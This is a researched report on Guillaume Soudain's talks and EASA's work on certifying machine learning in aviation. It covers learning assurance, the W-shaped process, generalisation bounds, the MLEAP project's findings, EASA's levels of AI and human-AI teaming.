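# Guillaume Soudain's talks and interviews on certifying AI in aviation

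## Who Guillaume Soudain is and why machine learning is hard to certify

Guillaume Soudain is a software certification specialist at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the European Union. He has led the agency's work on artificial intelligence since 2018 and has been the main person explaining it publicly, at conferences, in webinars and in the trade press. Most of that work concerns machine learning (ML), in which engineers fit software to data instead of writing it rule by rule. ML is hard to certify because aviation authorities approve software largely by examining how people wrote it, and a neural network's behavior comes from training rather than from rules people wrote.

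### From helicopter flight controls to the AI programme

*Panel* (Torens and Nagarajan, 2025), a programme note for a symposium in Göttingen, gives the fullest account of Soudain's career. From 2001 to 2006 he worked as a software engineer on automatic flight control systems in the European helicopter industry. He joined EASA in 2006 as an expert in software and airborne electronic hardware, in the directorate that certifies aircraft. In 2014 he became senior software expert, in charge of coordinating the software side of certification across the agency.

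He also sat on the joint European and American committee that wrote the current standard for airborne software, according to his biography in *Speakers* (2020), a page from the computer safety conference SafeComp 2020. The standard is called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. He therefore knows firsthand the method that ML does not fit.

By 2020 he was leading EASA's AI task force, which was responsible for carrying out AI Roadmap 1.0, the agency's first plan for admitting AI to aviation. One early partner was Daedalean, a Zürich start-up developing an autopilot meant to replace the human pilot. In a Daedalean statement, its chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, called the work with "the group led by Guillaume Soudain" smooth and efficient, though as a partner he was not an independent judge. Soudain became AI Programme Manager in 2022. He also represents EASA in WG-114/G-34, the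 joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE that is writing an industry standard for machine learning.

He probably still holds the post in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The latest dated document to give his title, the Göttingen note of November 2025, lists him as AI Programme Manager. EASA (2026) named no speakers on the event page for its September 2026 AI conference. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* mentions an update there on the agency's proposed AI rules by its unnamed "rulemaking manager for AI", but that may well be a separate job.

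### How airborne software wins approval

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, summarises the legal requirement roughly as follows: an avionic system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. To show that a system meets this requirement, a company can follow industry standards that EASA recognises as "acceptable means of compliance". The standard for software is DO-178C, and companion standards cover the surrounding system (ARP4754A) and the electronic hardware (DO-254).

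Engineers usually draw the process as a V. Going down the left side, they derive software requirements from the functions that the aircraft's designers have allocated to a system, turn those requirements into a design and write the code. Going up the right side, they test the code against the design and the requirements. At every step they record the links between these items so that each can be traced in both directions.

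For example, a requirement might be that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below a set height with its landing gear up. An assessor can trace it to the few lines of code that check height and gear position, and then to the tests that run those lines. The assessor can also start from any line of code and ask which requirement it serves. If there is no answer, the line needs explaining, because it may do something nobody asked for.

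Development assurance is evidence that developers followed a disciplined process when they built a system. It does not yield a failure rate, which nobody knows how to measure for software. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper, non-binding guidance on AI published in March 2024, that safety assessments treat only hardware as liable to random failure and do not quantify the reliability of software. If the developers used a recognised method throughout, the authority accepts that they have reduced the risk of a dangerous error far enough.

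The authority expects a more demanding development process for software whose failure would have more severe effects. More severe failures must also be less probable, and the software involved needs a higher development assurance level. The levels run from E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, up to A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

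### A camera that finds the runway

Suppose an aircraft carries a camera, and software must find the runway in the picture to help the pilot land. EASA worked through a case like this with Daedalean. In his slide deck *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0*, Soudain (2020) put runway detection first among the use cases for trying out the agency's guidance.

To build it the traditional way, developers would have to write down what a runway looks like. Vidot and colleagues use the same example and conclude that neither text nor formal models can define every appearance a runway may have, given the weather, the light and the sensor's biases. Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions, and label the runway in each. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs match the labels closely enough. The developers freeze the weights and install the network.

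The assessor's questions no longer have useful answers. The requirement to find the runway traces to the entire network, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves, or whether it serves any. The code is readable, but it multiplies and adds, and the same lines would run if the developers had trained the network to find lakes. No line describes what a runway looks like, so the assessor can't trace the requirement to any particular line. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised also helps little, because a single photograph exercises nearly all of it in a typical network.

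The data takes the place of the missing specification. Vidot and colleagues acknowledge that this is a bet that "the data experience will complete the requirement capture". To make the bet reasonable, developers have to describe the conditions in which the detector will operate and then show that their images represent those conditions. If the images include hardly any wet runways at dusk, the specification has a gap that a reviewer will not find by reading requirements. Mislabelled or biased images can also teach the network unintended behaviour, which the usual checks cannot measure or prevent. Even a slight disturbance of the input may spoil the output.

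Torens and Nagarajan conclude that, because different data produce different behaviour, handling data needs the same rigour that aviation already applies to code. EASA calls its answer learning assurance, a counterpart of development assurance that covers data, training and the trained model.

Machine learning also poses a problem that better record-keeping would not solve. In conventional software, a wrong output points to a mistake that someone made and can correct, but a runway detector will miss some runways even if its developers made no mistakes, because training produces a good fit and never a perfect one. The established practice of not requiring a failure rate from developers who follow a sound process therefore seems much harder to justify. EASA's concept paper acknowledges that the statistical nature of ML and the complexity of its models bring new limits on predictability.

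Vidot and colleagues expected no change to the regulation itself, provided that training ends before the software goes on board, but they found a gap in the standards beneath it. Pagetti (2022), presenting the work of a certification group of researchers and industry experts, also found a gap in the standards, saying that they do not address the learning phase and that the theory that might support new ones was immature and still changing.

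EASA adds that uncertainty is not new in safety-critical systems. In its guidance for large aeroplanes, it already acknowledges that data on component failures are often too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it asks applicants to allow for this conservatively. The point is fair but limited, because an imprecise failure rate applies to a known failure, while a network may fail in ways nobody has identified.

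### Levels of AI

How much evidence an ML system needs depends partly on what it is allowed to do. In its concept paper, EASA sorts systems into three levels, each with two subdivisions, according to how the system and its human user divide decisions and authority. The scheme builds on a model that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which separates four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. In the table below, the examples for 1B to 3A come from EASA, while those for 1A and 3B are based on its definitions.

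| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human user | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | A cockpit display outlines the runway that the camera has found |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports a decision | Full | The system suggests a radio frequency, and the pilot accepts or amends it |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically and may decide, while the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | At decision height the system continues the landing or goes around, and the pilot can overrule it |
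| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts with some independence and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot flies with a reduced crew and renegotiates tasks in spoken language |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while the user can override it when safety requires | Limited, upon an alert | A supervisor of a drone fleet ends one drone's flight after an alert |
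| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A drone completes its flight with nobody monitoring it |

The same technology can appear in different rows. A runway detector that draws an outline on a display is at Level 1A. The same network is at Level 1B if it feeds a function that recommends going around, and at Level 2A if the system continues or abandons the landing by itself while the pilot watches. Up to Level 2, the human user remains accountable for the operation, as today. At Level 3, authority passes to the machine, and EASA accepts that this will require rethinking who is accountable for the result.

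An applicant has to classify the system by the highest level it reaches and, in case of doubt, assume the higher one. The level then stays fixed, whereas on ordinary scales of automation a system may move up and down during a flight. The lower boundary is less clear than the table suggests. In EASA's overview, the user carries out all actions at Level 1. But according to a later note in the same paper, Level 1 can include automatic actions, depending on how the operator uses the system, and these don't affect the classification.

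The AI level also doesn't measure danger. A 1A function that outlines the wrong strip of ground could do far more harm than a 2A function that allocates parking stands. EASA therefore uses the AI level and the assurance level together to decide which of its objectives apply. The scheme is still changing. In a paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for automated information handling that has no direct user and no link to a decision.

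### What survives of the talks

Soudain has spoken often, but few of his own words are in print. Much of the record consists of agendas that give little more than a date and a title. EASA's *Conference Agenda* (2023) lists him as unveiling the second version of the roadmap on 16 May 2023. EASA (2024) scheduled him for twenty minutes on the roadmap's next phase on 2 July 2024, and EASA (2025) for another twenty on its progress on 27 August 2025. EASA links to video recordings of both days of the 2024 conference from a research project's page.

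Soudain is quoted directly less often, usually about timetables. Aviation Today's *Will FlytX Become Aviation Industry's First Artificially Intelligent Cockpit Co-Pilot* (2021) quoted him saying "We're still on time" in a webinar on the coming guidance. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported a statement Soudain made in Toulouse that October, but the part of the article outside the paywall paraphrases him.

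The slides are the richest material and the easiest to misread. In November 2020 Soudain and two colleagues presented a deck at a symposium on vertical take-off aircraft. EASA (2020) credits it to "the EASA AI project team", and pages with a name on them show where the speaker changes. Soudain's part included the building blocks of trustworthy AI and the development process for ML. Xavier Henriquel, a safety assessment expert, presented the part claiming that a guarantee of generalisation (a limit on how much worse a network may do on new data) is crucial. That claim is therefore not attributable to Soudain personally, and was probably the team's position rather than any one speaker's. Five years later, the roadmap was still agency material that others could present, and Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, did so in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

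A slide from an EASA team deck is therefore evidence of the agency's position and of what Soudain presented, but not of his personal opinion. The same is true of the concept paper, which lists him as author alongside a reviewer and an approver, and which EASA issued as its own. Research that he only introduced is even further removed. On 3 July 2024 he opened a day of results from MLEAP, a project on approving ML that an outside consortium carried out for EASA. According to the disclaimer in MLEAP's *Welcome to the EASA AI Days High-Level Conference* (2024), its views are not necessarily the agency's.

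Although Soudain had been leading the AI work since 2018, no talk of his from 2019 can be documented. The deck that lists runway detection appears to be the first item on record, dated 1 February 2020, but its file name begins with "2021 02". It belongs to an online series that, according to the Data Science in Aviation Workshop, followed an in-person event the year before and moved online "as with many other events". The move was probably due to the pandemic, which makes February 2021 the more likely date. His earliest talk with a secure date is "Towards AI trustworthiness", a keynote at SafeComp on 16 September 2020.

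## 2019 to 2022: the first roadmap and the case for learning assurance

Soudain's early talks all presented EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) or the guidance that grew out of it. In the roadmap's foreword, Patrick Ky, then the agency's executive director, asked how to establish public trust in AI, how to bring ethics into safety certification, how to prepare for certifying AI systems, and which standards and methods would help AI make flying safer. Soudain's SafeComp keynote of 16 September 2020, "Towards AI trustworthiness", had a narrower focus. According to its abstract, he asked how to build public confidence in AI, how to prepare the certification of machine learning, and how to prepare for the future of a fast-moving field. The abstract has no separate question about ethics and focuses on how much confidence people can place in deep learning in safety-critical uses.

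Two months later, Soudain was one of the speakers at the symposium on vertical take-off aircraft. According to EASA's slides, Alain Leroy, principal adviser to the certification director, presented the timetable.

At the online data science workshop, probably in February 2021, Soudain presented the timetable and listed four use cases for trying out the guidance: detecting runways, predicting aircraft trajectories, monitoring trainees' performance and estimating fuel consumption. The trainee case still had no partner. His slides also link to an interview, "Adapting regulation to AI", on the website of the company FlyInstinct.

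EUROCONTROL (2021), the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, announced the next event, a webinar on 28 April 2021 at which a panel chosen by EASA would present the roadmap and the first guidance. It is unclear whether Soudain spoke, because neither the announcement nor the listing of the recording, EUROCONTROL's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Guidance* (2021), names the panellists.

Singapore's aerospace industry association, AAIS, did name him as the speaker for a session on the same guidance. The session probably took place in 2022. The event page is undated, but the abstract mentions a December 2021 publication, and according to the biography he had "recently" taken over the AI programme. The abstract's opening is almost word for word the same as that of the SafeComp abstract.

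### Evidence about learning

In these talks, Soudain starts from the difficulty of tracing requirements into a trained network. In the roadmap, EASA accepted that its existing methods cannot deal with the parts of a design that come from training, and proposed learning assurance for them.

The full definition appears in EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, the first issue of its concept paper. Developers must work systematically to find and correct errors in the learning process. They must also provide "sufficient generalisation and robustness guarantees", meaning evidence that the model will handle new inputs and disturbed ones. Those guarantees go beyond what DO-178C requires for conventional software.

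Learning assurance is one of the roadmap's four building blocks of trustworthy AI, along with trustworthiness analysis, explainability and safety risk mitigation. Every applicant begins with the trustworthiness analysis, which covers safety, security and ethics. Explainability means giving people understandable information about how a system reached its result. EASA's example is a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a shortcut that a good accuracy score would hide. Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains when developers cannot open the "black box" far enough. They might add a human supervisor, a monitor that can switch the network off, or a conventional backup. Depending on the application, EASA expected to require more or less of each block except the trustworthiness analysis.

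EASA started with Level 1, assistance to humans, in line with the industry's own plans. It narrowed the first guidance further, to supervised learning, in which every training example includes the right answer, and to models whose weights do not change after approval. It wrote in the roadmap that learning in service is incompatible with current certification processes. These limits make the case much easier to defend, because the authority can examine a fixed model.

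The use cases were meant to show whether anyone could apply the guidance. Runway detection was the most developed. EASA and Daedalean had worked on it from July 2019 to March 2020 and published a 104-page extract of their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). EASA called it a first major step towards learning assurance, but noted that it rested on certain assumptions and a specific use case. A second project, on a camera system that detects other aircraft, ran until May 2021. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), has thirteen authors, including Soudain. The principal authors were EASA's Xavier Henriquel and Daedalean's Corentin Perret-Gentil.

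### The W-shaped process for a runway detector

At the 2020 symposium, Soudain presented the W-shaped process, a development cycle for ML that came out of the first joint project. It keeps the top of the traditional V, where engineers set the system's requirements at the start and verify them at the end, and replaces the lower part. The steps below follow EASA's guidance, but the details of the detector are illustrative.

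Engineers first write down what the detector must do and under which conditions. These conditions form its operational design domain, which might cover daylight approaches to paved runways, within a certain range of distances and angles, when visibility is above some minimum. One limit may depend on another. For example, the permitted distance may shrink as visibility falls.

The next step is data management. The team collects images that cover the domain, labels the runway in each and keeps records that trace every finished image back to its source. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and counting the images in each box. Six conditions with ten bands each give a million boxes, and EASA concedes that the method may not scale.

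The images must also occur in the right proportions. Statistical tests can check this for simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, but nobody can list every background a runway might have. The network may also learn from the wrong kind of image if the team takes its pictures with one camera and the aircraft carries another.

The team divides the images into three independent sets, for training, validation and testing. It also chooses the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and the measure of error. That measure has to reflect safety, because failing to detect a runway and mistaking a taxiway for one are not equally dangerous.

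The team trains candidate networks on the training images, compares them on the validation images, changes the settings and repeats the cycle until one performs well enough. It uses the test images only after that. Cima and colleagues corrected the first report on this point, calling its wording "somewhat misleading", because the test set does not belong in that cycle. If the detector fails and the team goes back to an earlier step, it may need a fresh set of test images, because repeatedly adjusting a network until it passes a test in effect trains it on that test.

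Besides measuring the network's average score, the team tests it on images with added noise, snow and fog, scenes at the limits of its domain, and awkward cases not derived from any requirement. The team also examines whether small changes in the training data would have produced a very different detector.

These tests form the middle peak of the W. In the second descent, engineers move the network from the development computers to the aircraft's hardware, which may require them to simplify it or store its weights less precisely. They then show that the installed version runs fast enough, fits in memory and has kept its measured performance. An independent check that the team used the data correctly closes the data cycle, and conventional verification of the requirements completes the process.

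The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later assessed the process with Daedalean, using a visual landing aid for small aircraft. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that in flight tests the system found both runways it had been trained on and runways it had not. The results are encouraging for the detector but are weaker evidence for the process, because Daedalean had helped design the process and a trial with a good detector cannot show whether the same steps would have exposed a bad one.

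### Generalisation guarantees

Testing the trained network has to settle how much worse the detector might do in service than it did in development. EASA defines the generalisation gap as

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error that developers measure on their own data and E_out is the error to expect in operation. Nobody can observe E_out in advance, so a guarantee takes the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

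Here ε is the largest gap the developers will tolerate, and δ is the risk they accept that their data happened to mislead them.

Developers can try to derive such a guarantee from the training data alone. One classic bound in EASA's guidance is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training images and d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. A flexible family can fit accidents of the data, so a larger d loosens the bound, while more data tighten it.

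If d is one million and the team has ten million images, the bound allows a gap of about 0.55. A detector that errs on 1% of its training images might then err on more than half of new ones. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledged that such bounds are often too large for neural networks "without an unreasonable amount of training data". According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), they are still too loose for large networks.

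A separate test set offers a way round, because the size of the network then drops out of the calculation. The following example is an illustration and does not come from Soudain. Take one finished network and n test images, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in service, and count each answer as right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured error rate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

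n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the team needs about 72,500 images. If the detector misses the runway in 0.5% of them, the team can conclude that the true miss rate is below 1.5%, with a one-in-a-million risk that the sample was misleading. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, multiplies the number of images needed by ten thousand, to about 725 million.

The formula applies to a single network finished before the team sees the test results. If the team tests 100 finished networks on the same images and picks the best, the first figure rises from 72,500 to about 95,600, because any of the 100 might have scored well by chance. If the team adjusts the networks in response to the results, the formula no longer holds.

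Independence is harder to achieve. Successive video frames from one approach are nearly identical, so a million frames may amount to only a few thousand independent trials. The formula is also valid only if the images match the conditions of actual service, and it provides no way to check that. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data was managed beforehand.

### Very rare failures

On large aeroplanes, the usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound at such low rates, and a detector that makes no mistakes in testing supports a stronger claim. At the same confidence, about 138,000 trials without an error would be enough to show an error rate below one in ten thousand. But showing a rate below one in a billion would still take nearly 14 billion independent trials without an error, which is impractical.

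EASA assesses the whole system and does not expect the network to reach such a figure alone. Under the guidance, developers estimate the error in operation from the measured error and the generalisation gap, and use the result in the system's safety assessment. If the system misses its target, they can constrain the learning further or change the architecture. EASA thought critical functions would probably need redundant ML components and other safeguards, such as a way to detect a failed component and revert to a backup without ML. The conventional parts should generally have the higher assurance level.

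For the runway detector, a monitor might reject images unlike those in the training data, and satellite navigation might supply a second estimate of the runway's position. If the detector fails once in 10,000 landings and the monitor once in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a billion landings. Redundancy thus avoids an impossible test, but developers must instead argue that the failures are independent. That is difficult because fog or glare could make both fail at once, especially if both learned from the same images.

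EASA also admitted that the estimated errors are averages, so a detector with a low overall error rate might still fail every time at one unusual airport. It called relating ML probabilities to safety analysis "challenging", said this needed more research, and expected at first to limit applications with ML items at assurance levels A and B. Henriquel's 2020 slide, which described traditional safety assessment as compatible with neural networks "with some adaptations", seems optimistic given these caveats. EASA later made quantifying generalisation guarantees one of the tasks of its MLEAP research project.

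When a network has few enough possible inputs, developers can check every one instead of a sample. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a method that compares the network with a table of correct answers at every point of a discretised input space and stores every deviation. This won't work for a camera, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms.

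### Approval by 2025, and the legal questions

The most prominent date in the roadmap was 2025, when industry expected the first approvals of ML systems. EASA listed it in the timeline as an industry forecast, along with single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous ones in 2035. Avionics International (2020) reported 2025 as EASA's expectation, but also printed a reply from an agency representative, who wrote that the first formal applications had arrived in 2019 and that 2025 was the applicants' own target. EASA itself committed to publishing the first guidance in 2021, so that applicants could use it during development.

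Lopez (2021) asked in the title of a two-part article, *Certification of AI systems by 2025*, whether the date was "utopia or reality". None of the AI initiatives she had followed in aviation had truly entered operations, and certification was one of the barriers. In the second part, she described the assurance framework as still in its early stages and explainability as hard to achieve, especially outside computer vision. She still welcomed the roadmap and did not predict a delay.

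EASA's reply makes clear who chose the date, but it does little to remove doubt about it, because companies seeking approval have reasons to be optimistic. The agency did meet its own deadline for the Level 1 guidance. It invited comments on a draft until 30 June 2021 (EASA, 2021) and published the first issue that December. The first approval was still expected in 2025, according to the headline of Dubois's October 2024 article.

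Other objections concerned the ideas behind the roadmap. In *Flying High for AI?* (2021), Emanuilov and Dheu, two legal researchers at the University of Leuven, argued that trustworthiness belongs to the institutions that evaluate and approve AI, not to the technology. They pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, after which people questioned the independence of the FAA's approval process.

Learning assurance fits their view better than the phrase "trustworthy AI" does, because it means giving an authority evidence to judge. But the authority must be able to judge that evidence, and in the roadmap EASA worried about a knowledge gap between its staff and industry experts. It relied on partnerships to close the gap. The drawback is that Daedalean helped shape a process that its own products would have to pass.

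Emanuilov and Dheu also found "ethical AI" too vague for a certification requirement. For example, if an airline uses a model of crew fatigue to assign routes, some crews may consistently get the less attractive ones, and it is unclear what would count as fair. EASA's later guidance includes an ethics questionnaire but leaves the assessment of fairness and effects on jobs to other authorities. This keeps EASA within its competence but does not clarify what "ethical AI" means.

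Their point about over-reliance applies directly to the plan to start with Level 1. Pilots may trust automation too much, a problem the two authors connect with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Pilots may stop checking an assistant that is almost always right, so leaving the decision to a human does not by itself make Level 1 a safe place to begin. The authors thought the roadmap had not dealt with this sufficiently. In the first issue of the concept paper, EASA partly addressed the problem by adding guidance on the explanations that users need during operations.

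They also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision and with some relief from the rules. EASA's partnership contracts with companies such as Daedalean gave both sides early experience, but the roadmap describes no such relief. Emanuilov and Dheu suggested that the industry might have to rethink and revise its existing standards for automation. EASA, by contrast, considered its aircraft design regulations open enough for ML once suitable means of compliance existed.

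The two authors conceded that liability lies outside EASA's remit, but they wanted the roadmap to address it. EASA had written in the introduction that the liability dimension "should also be considered", but its plan included no action on it. An accident may involve a manufacturer, an operator, a data supplier and an air traffic service, while the decision came from a model, which makes fault and causation hard to prove.

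The records that learning assurance requires could help a court find out what the developers did. They would not determine who pays if everyone followed the process and the detector still missed a runway. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, airlines already owe passengers compensation, up to a limit, without proof of fault. Compensation for people on the ground depends mostly on national law, and some European countries require proof of fault.

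## 2023 to mid-2024: human-AI teaming and the second round of guidance

In 2023 Soudain's talks moved on from AI that assists people to AI that takes some decisions itself. On 16 May he presented AI Roadmap 2.0 for half an hour at EASA's AI Days in Cologne (EASA, 2023). Alain Leroy, by then the agency's chief engineer, followed with a talk on the timeline towards autonomous AI. AIN's *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2023) reported that the new version drew on concrete use cases from industry, academia and research centres.

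Roadmap 2.0 also covers more kinds of AI. Version 1.0 had defined AI as technology that appears to emulate human performance. Version 2.0 took its definition from the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In *The AI Act and its impact on the aviation sector*, André, a European Commission official, later explained to EASA's audience that the Act bans a few uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones. The new definition covers logic-based and knowledge-based systems, statistical methods, and hybrids of these with ML. EASA noted that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based methods because of aviation's safety standards. The guidance in Issue 02 of the concept paper still applied only to ML.

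The most useful record of what Soudain thought unsolved, or at least presented as unsolved, is *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, an undated deck for an "Open Session". It presents Issue 02, published in March 2024, and advertises the conference of that July, so the talk dates from the spring or early summer. Soudain used several of the same slides on a panel at the 2024 Innovation Fair of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. The panel's slides, *AI Forces Impacting the Future of Aviation*, begin with the analyst Faggella. Soudain's part covers the roadmap, the rulemaking plan and EASA's own use of AI, but not his list of concerns.

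### Seven concerns

In the Open Session deck, Soudain lists seven concerns and presents EASA's concept of AI trustworthiness as the response. A table matches each concern to the relevant part of the guidance.

| Concern | EASA's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Development assurance does not suit learning and inference | Learning assurance and the W-shaped process |
| Data and knowledge may give an incomplete specification | A defined operational design domain, with requirements for the data that must cover it |
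| Developers must balance bias and variance | An account of this balance when choosing a type of model, and evidence that training is reproducible |
| Guarantees about the model, and against unintended behaviour, are hard to give | Quantified generalisation guarantees, and checks of stability and robustness |
| People can only partly predict and explain the system's behaviour | Explanations for engineers and investigators, separate ones for users, and measures to limit the remaining risk |
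| Humans and AI share authority | Human factors guidance that separates cooperation from collaboration |
| The system may adapt | Continuous monitoring and risk assessment |

On the first concern, EASA had a process that companies could try out. Boeing was applying the concept paper to an experimental system in partnership with the agency, and it told the July conference that the paper's approach to certification seemed viable, though some parts needed refining. This is early evidence from a sympathetic source, since the work was still under way and Boeing had proposed the partnership.

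Bias and variance have exact definitions. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x, f_D(x) the answer of a model trained on dataset D, and m(x) the average answer over many such datasets. Leaving aside noise in the data, the average squared error is

E[(f_D(x) − f(x))²] = (m(x) − f(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − m(x))²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is large when a model is too simple for the task. The second is the variance, which is large when the model depends too much on the particular data it was trained on. Developers can estimate both by retraining the model on different samples. But these are averages, and a good balance between them does not rule out a serious error in a rare situation.

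### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP research project tested whether developers could meet the objectives on data, generalisation and robustness. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million in EU funding. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells mathematical verification of AI. In *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2*, a deck from May 2023, EASA put guarantees about models first among its three main challenges for the new guidance, ahead of explanations for users and ethics. EASA (2024) scheduled Soudain to introduce the project's results with Xavier Henriquel on 3 July and to close the conference that afternoon.

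The team tried its methods on small, mostly public datasets and then on three aviation cases. One system transcribed air traffic controllers' radio instructions, and another looked for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third replaced the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with 45 neural networks.

According to EASA's (2024) slides, the team found more than 80 ways to check that a dataset covers its whole domain (completeness) in the right proportions (representativeness). It tested about 20, and most did not work without adaptation. The two aims can also conflict. When the team added altered copies of the damage photographs, it judged the data more complete but less representative. Rare conditions pose the same problem for a runway detector, because a dataset with enough images of them for training will show them more often than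 they occur in real flights.

One version of the damage detector's dataset had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. The detector scored about 62% on dents and 41% on lightning strikes, against a target of 95%. Airbus's transcription model did very well on Airbus recordings from a few French airports but poorly on public recordings from elsewhere in Europe. The team suspected that the model had fitted the airports and microphones in its training data too closely, a problem that testing only on recordings from those airports would have missed.

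The team selected 17 theoretical bounds on generalisation and confirmed that they are too loose for large networks. Calculating the bounds after training instead of before made them tighter, but they were tight only for small networks with a great deal of data. Henriquel and his colleague François Triboulet, giving the agency's view, concluded that "ensuring generalisation remains a challenge" and called it a key to approving more critical systems. The consortium had therefore not found a workable way to meet EASA's demand for quantified guarantees on the large networks that vision systems typically use.

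The robustness work included a classifier that detects craters in images from space with more than 95% accuracy. The team used formal methods to calculate limits on the network's output for every possible combination of small changes to the pixel values. The better of two methods proved the answer stable for 1,212 of 1,312 images when each pixel could vary by up to one step, but for only 157 when it could vary by up to two.

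A failed proof doesn't show that the network would get the image wrong, because the calculated limits are wider than the true ones. The other method cleared only 72 images at two steps, so at least 85 of its failures came from the method, not the network. The team left open how much of the remaining instability was real. In EASA's assessment, formal methods can check stability but scale poorly, statistical tests handle complex inputs poorly, and practical trials depend on expert judgement. None of them can establish that a large vision model has no unintended behaviour anywhere in its domain.

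The MLEAP team also objected to part of EASA's guidance, the objective that developers analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. The team tested this stability by removing training data and retraining. It found little research on the subject and saw a high risk that applicants would struggle to comply. EASA replied that it would clarify the objective in the concept paper.

### Cooperation, collaboration and authority

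Issue 02 extended EASA's guidance to Level 2 systems, which, according to EASA's announcement, "automatically take decisions under human oversight". In cooperation (2A), the system helps the user achieve their own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration (2B), the user and the system work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes. They therefore need a shared understanding of the situation and a good way to communicate.

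One of the use cases in Issue 02 is Boeing's automatic taxi system. As Boeing described it in July 2024, the system receives a taxi clearance by radio, interprets it, plans a route and reads the clearance back. It steers the aircraft across the airport, using sensors to find its position and avoid obstacles. The crew switch it on and monitor it, and can override or disconnect it at any time. Boeing and EASA were studying it as both a Level 2A system and a more independent Level 3A system.

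A controller might tell the aircraft to stop before a runway, and the system might miss that part of the instruction. At Level 2A, the crew have full authority to stop the aircraft, but that helps only if they notice the mistake in time. A Level 2B system might also offer to take over taxiing while the pilot deals with a fault. The pilot and the system would then have to keep track at every moment of which was steering and which was watching for traffic.

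Some experts objected to the idea of teaming itself. Trung Pham of the FAA listed "Do NOT personify AI" among his agency's guiding principles and said the FAA views AI as a tool. A respondent to EASA's ethics survey called it unacceptable to describe AI as a teammate. EASA's ethics team also treats AI as a tool, so the dispute is partly about wording. In practice, though, EASA keeps the human accountable up to Level 2, so a pilot working with a 2B system may have to answer for decisions over which they had only partial authority. Another respondent made a similar point about maintenance, saying they could certify that an automated check had taken place but not that its result was good.

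The survey drew 231 valid replies from aviation professionals with some link to AI. Only 20% rejected teaming with an AI system, while 34% rejected one that could start a go-around by itself. The most unpopular scenario, rejected by 49%, was having to work without the AI after it had done the job for a considerable time. This is a difficulty for Level 2A, where the user's authority depends on still being able to do the task. The respondents were not a random sample, so the comparison between scenarios is more informative than the percentages themselves.

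### What a pilot or controller needs to know

Users and engineers need different explanations. An engineer may want to know which pixels led a network to report an obstacle, but a taxiing pilot has no use for that. At the July conference, Soudain's colleagues said that explanations should help users predict what the system will do, understand its decisions and trust it. They listed timing, understandability, level of detail and validity as qualities to consider.

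For the taxi system, a good explanation might be the clearance as the system interpreted it, with the planned route and stopping point drawn on a map. It would have to appear before the aircraft moved, with more detail available if the crew asked. It would also have to be valid, meaning the map shows the route the system will follow. A clear but wrong explanation would be worse than none, because it would reassure the crew when they should intervene.

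Controllers may sometimes need less explanation. Thales presented a tool in which a neural network proposes new routes for aircraft that are about to come too close together. Existing certified software checks each proposal, and the controller sees only those that pass. The controller can judge a route without knowing how the network found it. This works because checking a route is much easier than finding one, but some tasks are not much easier to check than to do. To check whether a camera has missed an obstacle, for example, the pilot may have to look for it too.

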